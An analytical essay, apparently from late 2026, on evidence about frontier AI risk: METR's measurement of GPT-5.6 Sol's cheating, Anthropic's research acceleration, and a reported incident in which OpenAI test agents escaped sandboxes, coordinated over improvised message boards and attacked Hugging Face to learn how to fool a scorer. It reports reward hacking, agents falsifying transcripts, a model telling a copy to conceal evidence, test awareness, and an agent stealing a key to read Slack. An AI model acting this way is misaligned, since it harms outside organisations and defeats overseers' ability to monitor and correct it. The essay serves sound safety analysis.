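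METR (2026) found in June that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same type of agent program. METR defines cheating, a form of reward hacking, as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would decide its score. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

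METR had to decide how to count these attempts. The table uses a hypothetical model that attempts ten long tasks, solving two honestly, failing two and cheating on six. It shows this model's success rate under three scoring rules, next to METR's actual estimates for Sol.

| Treatment of cheating | Success in the example | Sol's 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 2 of 10 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
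| Discard the attempt | 2 of 4 | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | 8 of 10 | over 270 hours | not reported |

The highest estimate is almost 24 times the lowest, although all the estimates come from the same runs. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that an estimate of 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6 and below Mythos.

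METR normally counts cheating as failure. This probably underestimates what a model could do honestly, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating assumes that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on the rest, but it may cheat most on tasks it can't solve. In Sol's case, discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

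The best rule depends on what the reader wants to know. A company that needs working software should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about a system breaking out of its restrictions has more reason to take the cheating into account, because finding an exploit in a guarded environment takes skill. But finding a clever way to read a hidden answer is not evidence that the model can finish a 270-hour project. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement, and added that the wording of instructions and prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

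### What METR concluded about Sol anyway

METR nevertheless concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places the model below even the High threshold, which is lower than Critical.

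The conclusion is plausible, but the trend is the weakest evidence for it. When the direct measurement has failed, a developer most needs to know whether a large jump has happened, and a trend can only show that one would be unusual. The other benchmark scores are better evidence because they come from the model itself.

A confidentiality agreement also required OpenAI's staff to review and approve METR's post. METR's informal understanding was that they would check only for confidential information, and it said it had changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have stopped METR from publishing conclusions that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

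Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI noticed and reported such incidents. METR found this reassuring, as a sign that OpenAI would also catch more serious tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

As Carlsmith warned, methods that catch clumsy misbehaviour may not work on a model that hides it well. Some of the incidents OpenAI reported already involved a model telling another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR said that checking whether models are learning to evade monitoring would require deep access to developers' internal systems.

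### How much of Anthropic's research does AI do?

The horizon of a single model matters less if AI systems are speeding up the development of the next ones. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Around the same time, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

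Claude's share of research work is different from how much it speeds up research. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast, and possibly faster if Claude also helped people with their share. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the Opus 5.5 card gives an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times, which is consistent with both of Anthropic's statements.

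Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that same month that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI was driving its advances. This too is compatible with a pace that had not yet doubled, because AI that speeds up AI research by half, or even by a tenth, is still contributing to its own improvement.

From mid-August to late October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Allowing for other sources of error, METR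 said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3.

These findings conflict less with the September system card than they seem to. METR's main estimate was close to double, but its interval included lower values. METR also had data on newer, unreleased Anthropic models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR gave this as the reason its figure was higher than the 1.7 in the system card for another model, Haiku 5.5.

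METR's rough guess was that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration in progress. If the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times its earlier level. Someone could therefore accept METR's central estimate and still deny that AI had doubled the pace of research.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals by saying that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other companies accelerate. That may be a good reason, but without the evidence the public has to rely on METR's judgement. METR also said that much of the missing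 evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The published result depends on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times across methods, and says the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One explanation METR considered is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, making its later growth seem faster. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

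Staff surveys gave much larger numbers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the company's best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, citing the survey's sample size, framing and lack of detail in its questions. It concluded that the report did not adequately support its findings on automated research.

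Even an accurate answer of 12 would not mean that the whole company was moving 12 times as fast. Suppose coding takes up half of a researcher's time and AI makes it 12 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. The researcher then works only about 1.8 times as fast overall. Kwa, a METR researcher, has similarly argued that a large rise in code output need not speed up research equally, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

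METR also disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's models had crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 2026 was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, and that Anthropic's public report understated how much progress was accelerating. These views are compatible because an early-warning threshold is supposed to be crossed before the danger arrives.

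### Real research tasks at OpenAI

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam disputes that AI is improving as quickly as these figures suggest. He argues that benchmarks favour neat tasks with clear answers and so exaggerate what AI can do in a real laboratory. He calculates that AI agents succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He finds that the length of the tasks that agents could reliably complete at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than popular extrapolations predict.

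OpenAI's own account of the same work, *Research acceleration*, sounds much more impressive. It reports that agents' success rate rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rates varied widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and at only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

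Both accounts can be right. Fitting METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's two success rates for each month, with three-hour and six-hour tasks standing roughly for the two groups, gives the following horizons:

| Month in 2026 | Length completed 50% of the time | Length completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| March | about 55 minutes | about 13 minutes |
| October | about 2 hours 20 minutes | about 17 minutes |

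The 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, while the 80% horizon grew by only about 30%. Agents improved much more at long tasks than at doing short ones reliably. The 80% figures are rough, because they extend a curve well below the shortest tasks used to draw it. Even so, progress will look much slower to someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised than to someone who asks whether it can sometimes finish half a day's work.

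Other tests of less tidy work support Naam's view that benchmarks overstate practical ability. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard expected of an employee. In November, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's own tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. One task asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

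These results show that AI still lacks some of the judgement that research needs, but they don't rule out a doubling of Anthropic's pace. People can supply the judgement while AI does more of the coding and monitoring, and METR's interviews suggested that most of the speed-up came from this kind of assistance. An agent that fails half the time can also save work if people can check its results quickly.

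Naam and METR disagree more directly about why Anthropic sped up. Naam thinks much of the change came from Anthropic catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seemed to explain much of it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but this does not rule out spending on staff, data and experiments.

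Anthropic's Fable 5.2 is now one of the two top models on Epoch AI's index, so the company has little catching up left to do. If catching up was the main reason for its faster progress, Anthropic should slow to the pace of the other leading developers. If AI assistance was the main reason, Anthropic should keep its faster pace, and other companies that use AI as heavily should speed up too.

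## The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents: what the developer expected and what happened

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported the model's cheating. By then, agents in OpenAI's own training runs had been passing each other unauthorised messages for weeks, and the people who could have acted did not realise how much this mattered. In July, about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face. Nine days after the attack began, OpenAI connected it to its own models.

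### What OpenAI was testing and what it assumed

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each task gives an agent software with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden string of characters. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do so that it could choose suitable safeguards before a release. It therefore switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests from customers and let some agents reason for much longer than its products allow. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release, and the rest ran on Sol.

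OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that it had tested and believed would contain them. It also expected tens of thousands of agents to work separately, each on its own task. In many training runs, OpenAI used a second model to monitor what agents wrote while reasoning, but it did not do so in these tests. The agents got out of their test environment and onto the internet.

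OpenAI was running the test because it did not know how well the models could hack, but the sandbox had to be strong enough to contain them even in the worst case. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company had designed its controls around its understanding of the threat at the time. When a developer does this, the more it underestimates the model, the further its containment falls short of what it needs.

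### Ten weeks of signs

Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to act on several warnings. The main warnings appear below, with OpenAI's response to each.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file | Nothing at the time |
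| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test who were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents crashed an internal service | OpenAI repaired the service, which erased the message board, and resumed testing |
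| 8–13 July | Agents set up new message boards and attacked Hugging Face | Nothing at the time |
| 19–20 July | A security alert led OpenAI to the agents' activity | It stopped the tests and linked the activity to Hugging Face |

Staff had seen agents using message boards at least twice before the July outage. The team that handled the outage found that agents had gained administrator access to the service, and it fixed the flaws the agents had used. But the fixes did not change the agents' tendency to look for ways to communicate, and they were looking again a day after testing resumed.

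Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had reported the intrusion to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents had carried out the attack.

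Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that when OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, it named Sol and an even more capable pre-release model. In August, OpenAI described the second model as comparable in scale to Sol and not intended for release. Both descriptions can be true, since models of the same size can differ in capability, but someone who read only the August account might underestimate how capable the second model was.

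OpenAI later calculated that its reasoning monitors, had they been running, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI based it on the monitoring system it had in August, after studying the incident. Still, the monitors apparently failed because OpenAI had switched them off for these tests, not because the agents evaded them.

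This matters for the dispute between Ruth, who thought monitoring would fail 2% of the time, and Omar, who thought it would fail 40% of the time. Suppose a monitor catches 98% of dangerous behaviour wherever it runs, but a company runs it on only 60% of its agents' work. The monitor would miss 2% of the dangerous behaviour in the work it covers, as Ruth thought, but the company would miss about 41% overall, which is close to Omar's estimate.

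It is also unclear how much Hugging Face's defenders did to end the attack. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR does not know why, but suspects that an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Other agents went on to attack OpenAI's own network and had administrator control of one of its research clusters by 19 July.

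### What the agents wanted

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's reports. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, had spent six days at OpenAI. They examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files.

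METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. The agents divided the work, and some coordinated large groups of others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with a single coordinator.

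In July, most people thought the agents were looking for the answers to their test. Fortune (2026) described them as searching Hugging Face's data for solutions, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR's report gave reason to doubt this. Greenblatt (2026), a Redwood researcher, writes in a summary of the report that within four hours the agents had found a way to work out the answer to any ExploitGym task. They attacked Hugging Face more than two days later.

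The agents carried on because they had read the research paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had found each answer and fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed without the attack.

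OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on the search for solutions. It calls attempts to look up answers online a primary driver of the incident, though it also reports that many agents kept going for days after they had the right answer. The agents were probably looking for both solutions and information about the scorer. Greenblatt says that learning about the scorer was the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack, and that others wanted particular solutions, or credentials and computers for the group to share.

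METR's evidence on motive is unusually direct because the agents wrote out their reasoning at length. There was far too much of this reasoning for three people to read, so METR had Sol do most of the analysis, even though Sol had taken part in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and could not rule out that Sol had misled them.

### Why the motive matters

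An agent whose goal is a good score, rather than just an answer, may have reasons to continue after it finds the answer. The score also depends on the scorer, the records the scorer reads and the computers that store them, so control over any of these would help the agent raise it. In July, the agents acquired passwords, servers and administrator rights that nobody meant them to have. This was power-seeking by the definition used here, though the agents did not need to value power for its own sake to do it.

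The agents also sought power for a small goal. They were trying to pass a test, and nothing METR reports suggests that they wanted lasting control over anyone. Someone who thinks disempowerment would require a system with long-term ambitions can accept all of METR's findings without changing their mind. But the attack is a real example of what others fear, which is that ordinary goals can lead a capable system to seize resources. In this case, the agents were also mistaken about what their goal required.

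Some agents also tried to hide their cheating. At least 20% of those METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% managed to make a transcript misrepresent what they had done. The cases METR found were small, obvious trials, and the agents nearly always meant to fool the scorer rather than a person. That is reassuring about their intentions, but human investigators rely on the same records, and agents that have learned to falsify them to fool a scorer could also do so to fool people.

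Some agents behaved as if they cared about more than their own scores. They volunteered for experiments that could make them fail their own tasks but might teach the others how the scorer worked. Others recruited volunteers and pressured agents with little time left. OpenAI thinks this cooperation came from its training, which rewards models for working together through an official tool. If that is right, training for a useful skill led agents with separate tasks to pursue a project that no human had assigned.

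One agent noted that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised and might do harm, and it paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as permission and continued. Other agents refused to take part and called the attack unethical, so the models could recognise that it was wrong but did not act on this consistently.

METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the two questions most relevant to disempowerment: whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern. OpenAI also chose the dates that METR could investigate, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says it disclosed in the report any removal that was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

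### Was it a rare accident?

OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that required a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". Some tasks were impossible, the models persisted for a long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their instructions.

The evidence for the role of impossible tasks is strong. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they reasoned.

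But these conditions make each other more likely, so their combination is less of a coincidence than it sounds. An agent with an impossible task keeps working because it hasn't finished. The longer it works, the more likely it is to explore its surroundings and find other agents in the same position. Anyone who runs thousands of persistent agents on a set of tasks that includes broken ones should expect some agents to do this.

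Much the same thing had already happened in May, during training on tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. One agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using documents it could not open, and another needed a missing file about proteins. Agents in those training runs reached the internet without permission, left notes for one another, and used Hugging Face credentials that other people had accidentally exposed. The July attack was much larger and did more damage.

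When OpenAI reviewed its training records after the attack, it also found that this behaviour had increased during one of the training runs that produced its research model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. Some agents succeeded by breaking out of the task's limits. One had to recreate a program without seeing it, but got into the place where the original was stored and copied it. It received the reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. If OpenAI had reviewed the records earlier, it would have had evidence about the model's disposition before it ran the test.

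### Similar incidents at other developers

Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models had also broken into real organisations' systems in misconfigured tests since April. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, though these vary in seriousness and few involved an attack on an outsider.

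OpenAI ran the July test on its own computers, so an outside partner's mistake cannot explain the attack on Hugging Face. Some other incidents did involve outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute and Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, but Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI described those incidents as separate from the attack. A faulty test set-up shared by several companies would be the least worrying explanation, since one repair would fix the problem for all of them.

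The same cause can still affect developers that don't share a partner. They all train agents with rewards for finishing tasks, and OpenAI says that every current leading model games its rewards to some extent. They also test hacking skills in similar ways, and remove safeguards to do so. METR notes that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards, which is hard to explain as one engineer's configuration mistake.

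Suppose four developers each have a 10% chance of a serious incident in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, all four will have one in the same year only once in 10,000 years. If each has a 90% chance, all four will have one in about two years out of three. Incidents at many developers within a few months therefore suggest that the incidents share a cause or that each developer was likely to have one anyway, rather than that they were rare, unrelated accidents.

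If every company makes the same mistake, the tenth incident adds little to what the first showed about whether models are dangerous. It does show how widespread the mistake is, and a model that could exploit it at one company could probably exploit it at others.

### What the rival readings predict

In June 2026, before the attack, Amodei wrote that serious risks from AI autonomy "may not be far behind" those from hacking. He has since warned that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months. On this view, the agents in the July attack lacked only skill and a reason to hide from people, and newer models could soon have both.

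If that reading is right, later incidents will involve agents that stay hidden for longer, leave copies of themselves on computers their developer does not control, and come back after defenders remove them. Some of these incidents will also occur with ordinary safeguards switched on. If models improve a great deal over the next year and none of this happens, the view will have lost much of its support. Amodei's forecast is harder to test, because he said that a takeover could happen, which could be true even if one never does. He also needs to say what would count as taking over the internet. A swarm that controlled a million poorly protected machines would be a serious problem, but most of the internet would still work.

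Others see the attack as a test that went wrong after its designers removed the protections. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Willison (2026), a software developer, stressed that the company had turned off the model's guardrails. If this view is right, incidents will be concentrated in hacking tests, and models with their normal safeguards will rarely do anything similar. OpenAI's follow-up experiments support this view. When the company repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses in its products, the models' tendency to break into OpenAI's infrastructure fell, in the largest case by a factor of more than 100. A second model that reviews risky actions in those products would have flagged most of the dangerous steps.

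A hundredfold reduction would have left about seven of the 700 attackers. Seven agents could not have done what 700 did, and might never have found each other. But a single agent started the main message board, and a single agent found the credentials that made the attack possible. If OpenAI runs a hundred times as many agents, there would again be about 700 attackers, unless something else catches them.

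The missing safeguards also do not fully explain the attack. Nobody instructed the agents to attack Hugging Face. Their instructions limited them to the specified flaw in the specified program, and they discussed at length how to get around this limit. Removing the filters allowed them to hack but did not give them a reason to hack someone else. The incidents in May, which began with a spreadsheet and a protein file, are also difficult to explain as a side effect of hacking tests.

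A more general objection is that scenarios of AI catastrophe are unscientific, because nobody can observe the event and the people who predict it can always postpone it. This is a fair complaint about forecasts that lack a date or a clear outcome. But researchers can test narrower claims, such as that agents will cooperate without permission or tamper with their records, and in July both came true. Sceptics who raise this objection should be able to name a result that would count as a warning, because otherwise their own view can't be tested either.

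Even if the attack moves their estimates further apart, worried and sceptical people can agree on what to look for next. If a model with all its usual safeguards carried out a similar attack during ordinary work, that would be strong evidence against the view that the July attack was only the result of a badly run test. A year of good monitoring without such an attack, while far more agents do far more work, would strongly support that view.

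### The pauses that followed

OpenAI changed course once it understood what had happened. It stopped ExploitGym on 20 July and had stopped all use of the research model by 25 July. It then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported this pause lasted two weeks. The company also held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026).

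OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors on all training and tests in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. When one of the most serious alerts goes off, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they don't, they are expected to pause the activity. Under that rule, the on-call staff who let the test continue on 27 June would have had to justify doing so.

Anthropic also slowed down. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

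These pauses are better evidence than a promise would be, because they slowed the companies in a race with their competitors. OpenAI reported significant costs and delays to its research. The pauses show that a developer can correct an underestimate after the mistake has become public and harmed someone else. They are weaker evidence of how a developer will respond to a warning that only its own staff have seen. OpenAI had several such warnings in May and June, and the strongest action it took was to suspend its hacking tests for about two days in July.

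On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around its internet restrictions and put questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, and within days it had paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the wider pause to the discovery that agents had probed US government websites over the summer. On either account, the incident was much smaller than the one in July, and OpenAI reacted far more quickly. For the second time in three months, however, it had relied on restrictions that its agents could get past.

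## GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra: who must prove what before release

While OpenAI was still investigating the attack on Hugging Face, it found that a new model, Astra, might be able to break into well-protected systems without human help. Four weeks later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with the strongest hacking abilities restricted. At the end of September it shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Both times, OpenAI had to decide how much evidence of safety it needed and whether uncertainty should count for or against a release.

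### What "Critical" means in OpenAI's policy

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases existing risks of such harm, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

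A model counts as Critical in hacking if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. A High model needs strong safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development because it could do harm from inside the company. Under the policy, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough.

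A group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the group's advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The policy allows for outside testing but gives the testers no vote.

### From "cannot rule out" to a restricted release

OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* on 7 August 2026. Its staff had concluded the night before, after a few days of results, that they could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

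Whether this complied with the policy depends on whether OpenAI had already specified good enough safeguards. In 2025 it had expected to update the policy before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August Axios reported that the company was still rewriting it. OpenAI could reply that the policy requires adequate safeguards, not a finished document. But a company that writes its standard after building the model may be tempted to set it at what it can achieve.

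OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, reports that a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold because of the precautions, and that monitoring used about 20% as much computation as the activity it covered.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored perfectly on a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but it might have learned about some of those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version too, and found two previously unknown flaws in the process.

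OpenAI's security experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system without hints. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official version. It succeeded after another 12 hours. Astra took full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

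The results from Irregular, the outside testing company, fit the designation less well. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hardest practical challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two groups of testers may have meant different things by "hardened". The policy also requires success against "many" systems without giving a number. A strict reader could therefore say OpenAI had not proved that Astra was Critical, but the policy treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, which favours the higher level when there is doubt.

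OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. At first, the company let only a small group of testers use it for advanced hacking work, and planned to extend that access to more people who defend computer systems.

### The safeguards behind the release

OpenAI had to guard against customers who might use Astra for attacks and against Astra acting without permission. To address the first danger, it trained the model to refuse harmful requests. On a set of prompts designed to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the time and Sol 59%. If each attempt were independent, a person who tried ten such prompts on Astra would have a 59% chance of getting help at least once. OpenAI therefore added classifiers that check conversations for misuse, and made Astra refuse more requests from accounts it considers risky.

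For the second danger, OpenAI relied mainly on training Astra to respect limits. It also used monitors to read the model's reasoning and actions and to stop anything that looked unauthorised. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that these safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to hacking.

OpenAI tested whether Astra would stay within its permissions on some of the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test behind the July attack. It placed a vulnerable system nearby that the model was not allowed to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, gives Sol's rate as 48% and Astra's as zero.

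The UK AI Security Institute got a less reassuring result from a similar test. It simulated difficult hacking challenges in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident, and nothing in the simulation could reach a real system. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more clearly. A model can therefore have no failures in one test and fail in 12% of runs in another that seems similar. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that the lack of failures in its tests did not establish that Astra was reliable elsewhere.

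### Dangerous until shown safe, or safe until shown dangerous

Regulators generally require the producer of a new medicine to show that it is safe before selling it. Most software goes on sale without anyone's approval, and people who think it is harmful have to show why. OpenAI's policy uses both approaches. If a model's test scores stay below preset levels, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model is below the threshold and ask for nothing more. Once a model is above the threshold, the developer has to show that the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, so it applied the stricter rule before anyone had shown that Astra had reached that level.

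Suppose a test misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Before the test, Ruth thinks there is a 2% chance that a new model is dangerous, and Omar thinks there is a 30% chance. By Ruth's estimate, 20 out of 1,000 such models would be dangerous, and 4 of those would pass. Of the 980 safe ones, 882 would pass. For her, a model that passes therefore has a 4 in 886 chance of being dangerous.

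| | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of danger before the test | 2% | 30% |
| After a pass | 0.5% | 9% |
| After a flag | 14% | 77% |

Now suppose the company releases a model only if the chance of danger is below 1%, which is one way to treat models as dangerous until shown safe. The test then affects only Ruth's decision. She would release the model after a pass and hold it after a flag, while Omar would hold it either way. If the company instead releases any model unless it is more likely than not to be dangerous, the test affects only Omar's decision. He would release the model after a pass and hold it after a flag, while Ruth would release it either way.

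Omar could still satisfy the strict rule with more evidence. Three passes on independent tests of this quality would lower his estimate to about 0.5%. But if a dangerous model passes the first test because it recognises that it is being tested, it will probably pass the others for the same reason, and the extra passes would add little evidence.

When dangerous models are rare, the strict rule can stop many more safe models than dangerous ones. Among Ruth's 1,000 models, a company that holds back everything the test flags would stop 16 dangerous models and 98 safe ones, or about six safe models for each dangerous one. In Omar's version, it would stop 240 dangerous models and only 70 safe ones, so the same policy looks much easier to justify. In either case, holding back a model like Astra also deprives defenders of a tool for finding flaws before attackers do.

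A developer that may release any model not shown to be dangerous benefits from testing less. The strict rule, which requires the developer to show that the model is safe, encourages testing because too little of it delays the release. The developer may still be tempted to choose easy tests, so the strict rule works better when someone else chooses them.

A company can also apply different standards to different uses, as OpenAI did when it released Astra broadly but restricted advanced hacking. This helps against malicious customers, but it helps less when a model exceeds its instructions during ordinary work, because the same model handles both ordinary and restricted uses.

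### A pass from a model that recognises the test

If evaluation awareness raised the share of dangerous models that the test misses from 20% to 60%, then after a pass Ruth would put the chance that the model is dangerous at 1.3%, and Omar would put it at 22%. Ruth's estimate would then exceed the 1% limit, so she would also have to hold the model back.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had three days to examine a nearly final version of Astra. In one exercise, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But in 41.1% of samples, Astra mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in a test, up from 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same effort setting. The figure rose to 50.6% when Astra reasoned for as long as it could. Given this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour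 were not substantial evidence about whether Astra was aligned.

OpenAI's own evidence came from a more realistic test, which simulated how Astra and Sol would have continued 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to earlier models. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. In one case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. At these rates, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 serious flags for Astra and 1,350 for Sol.

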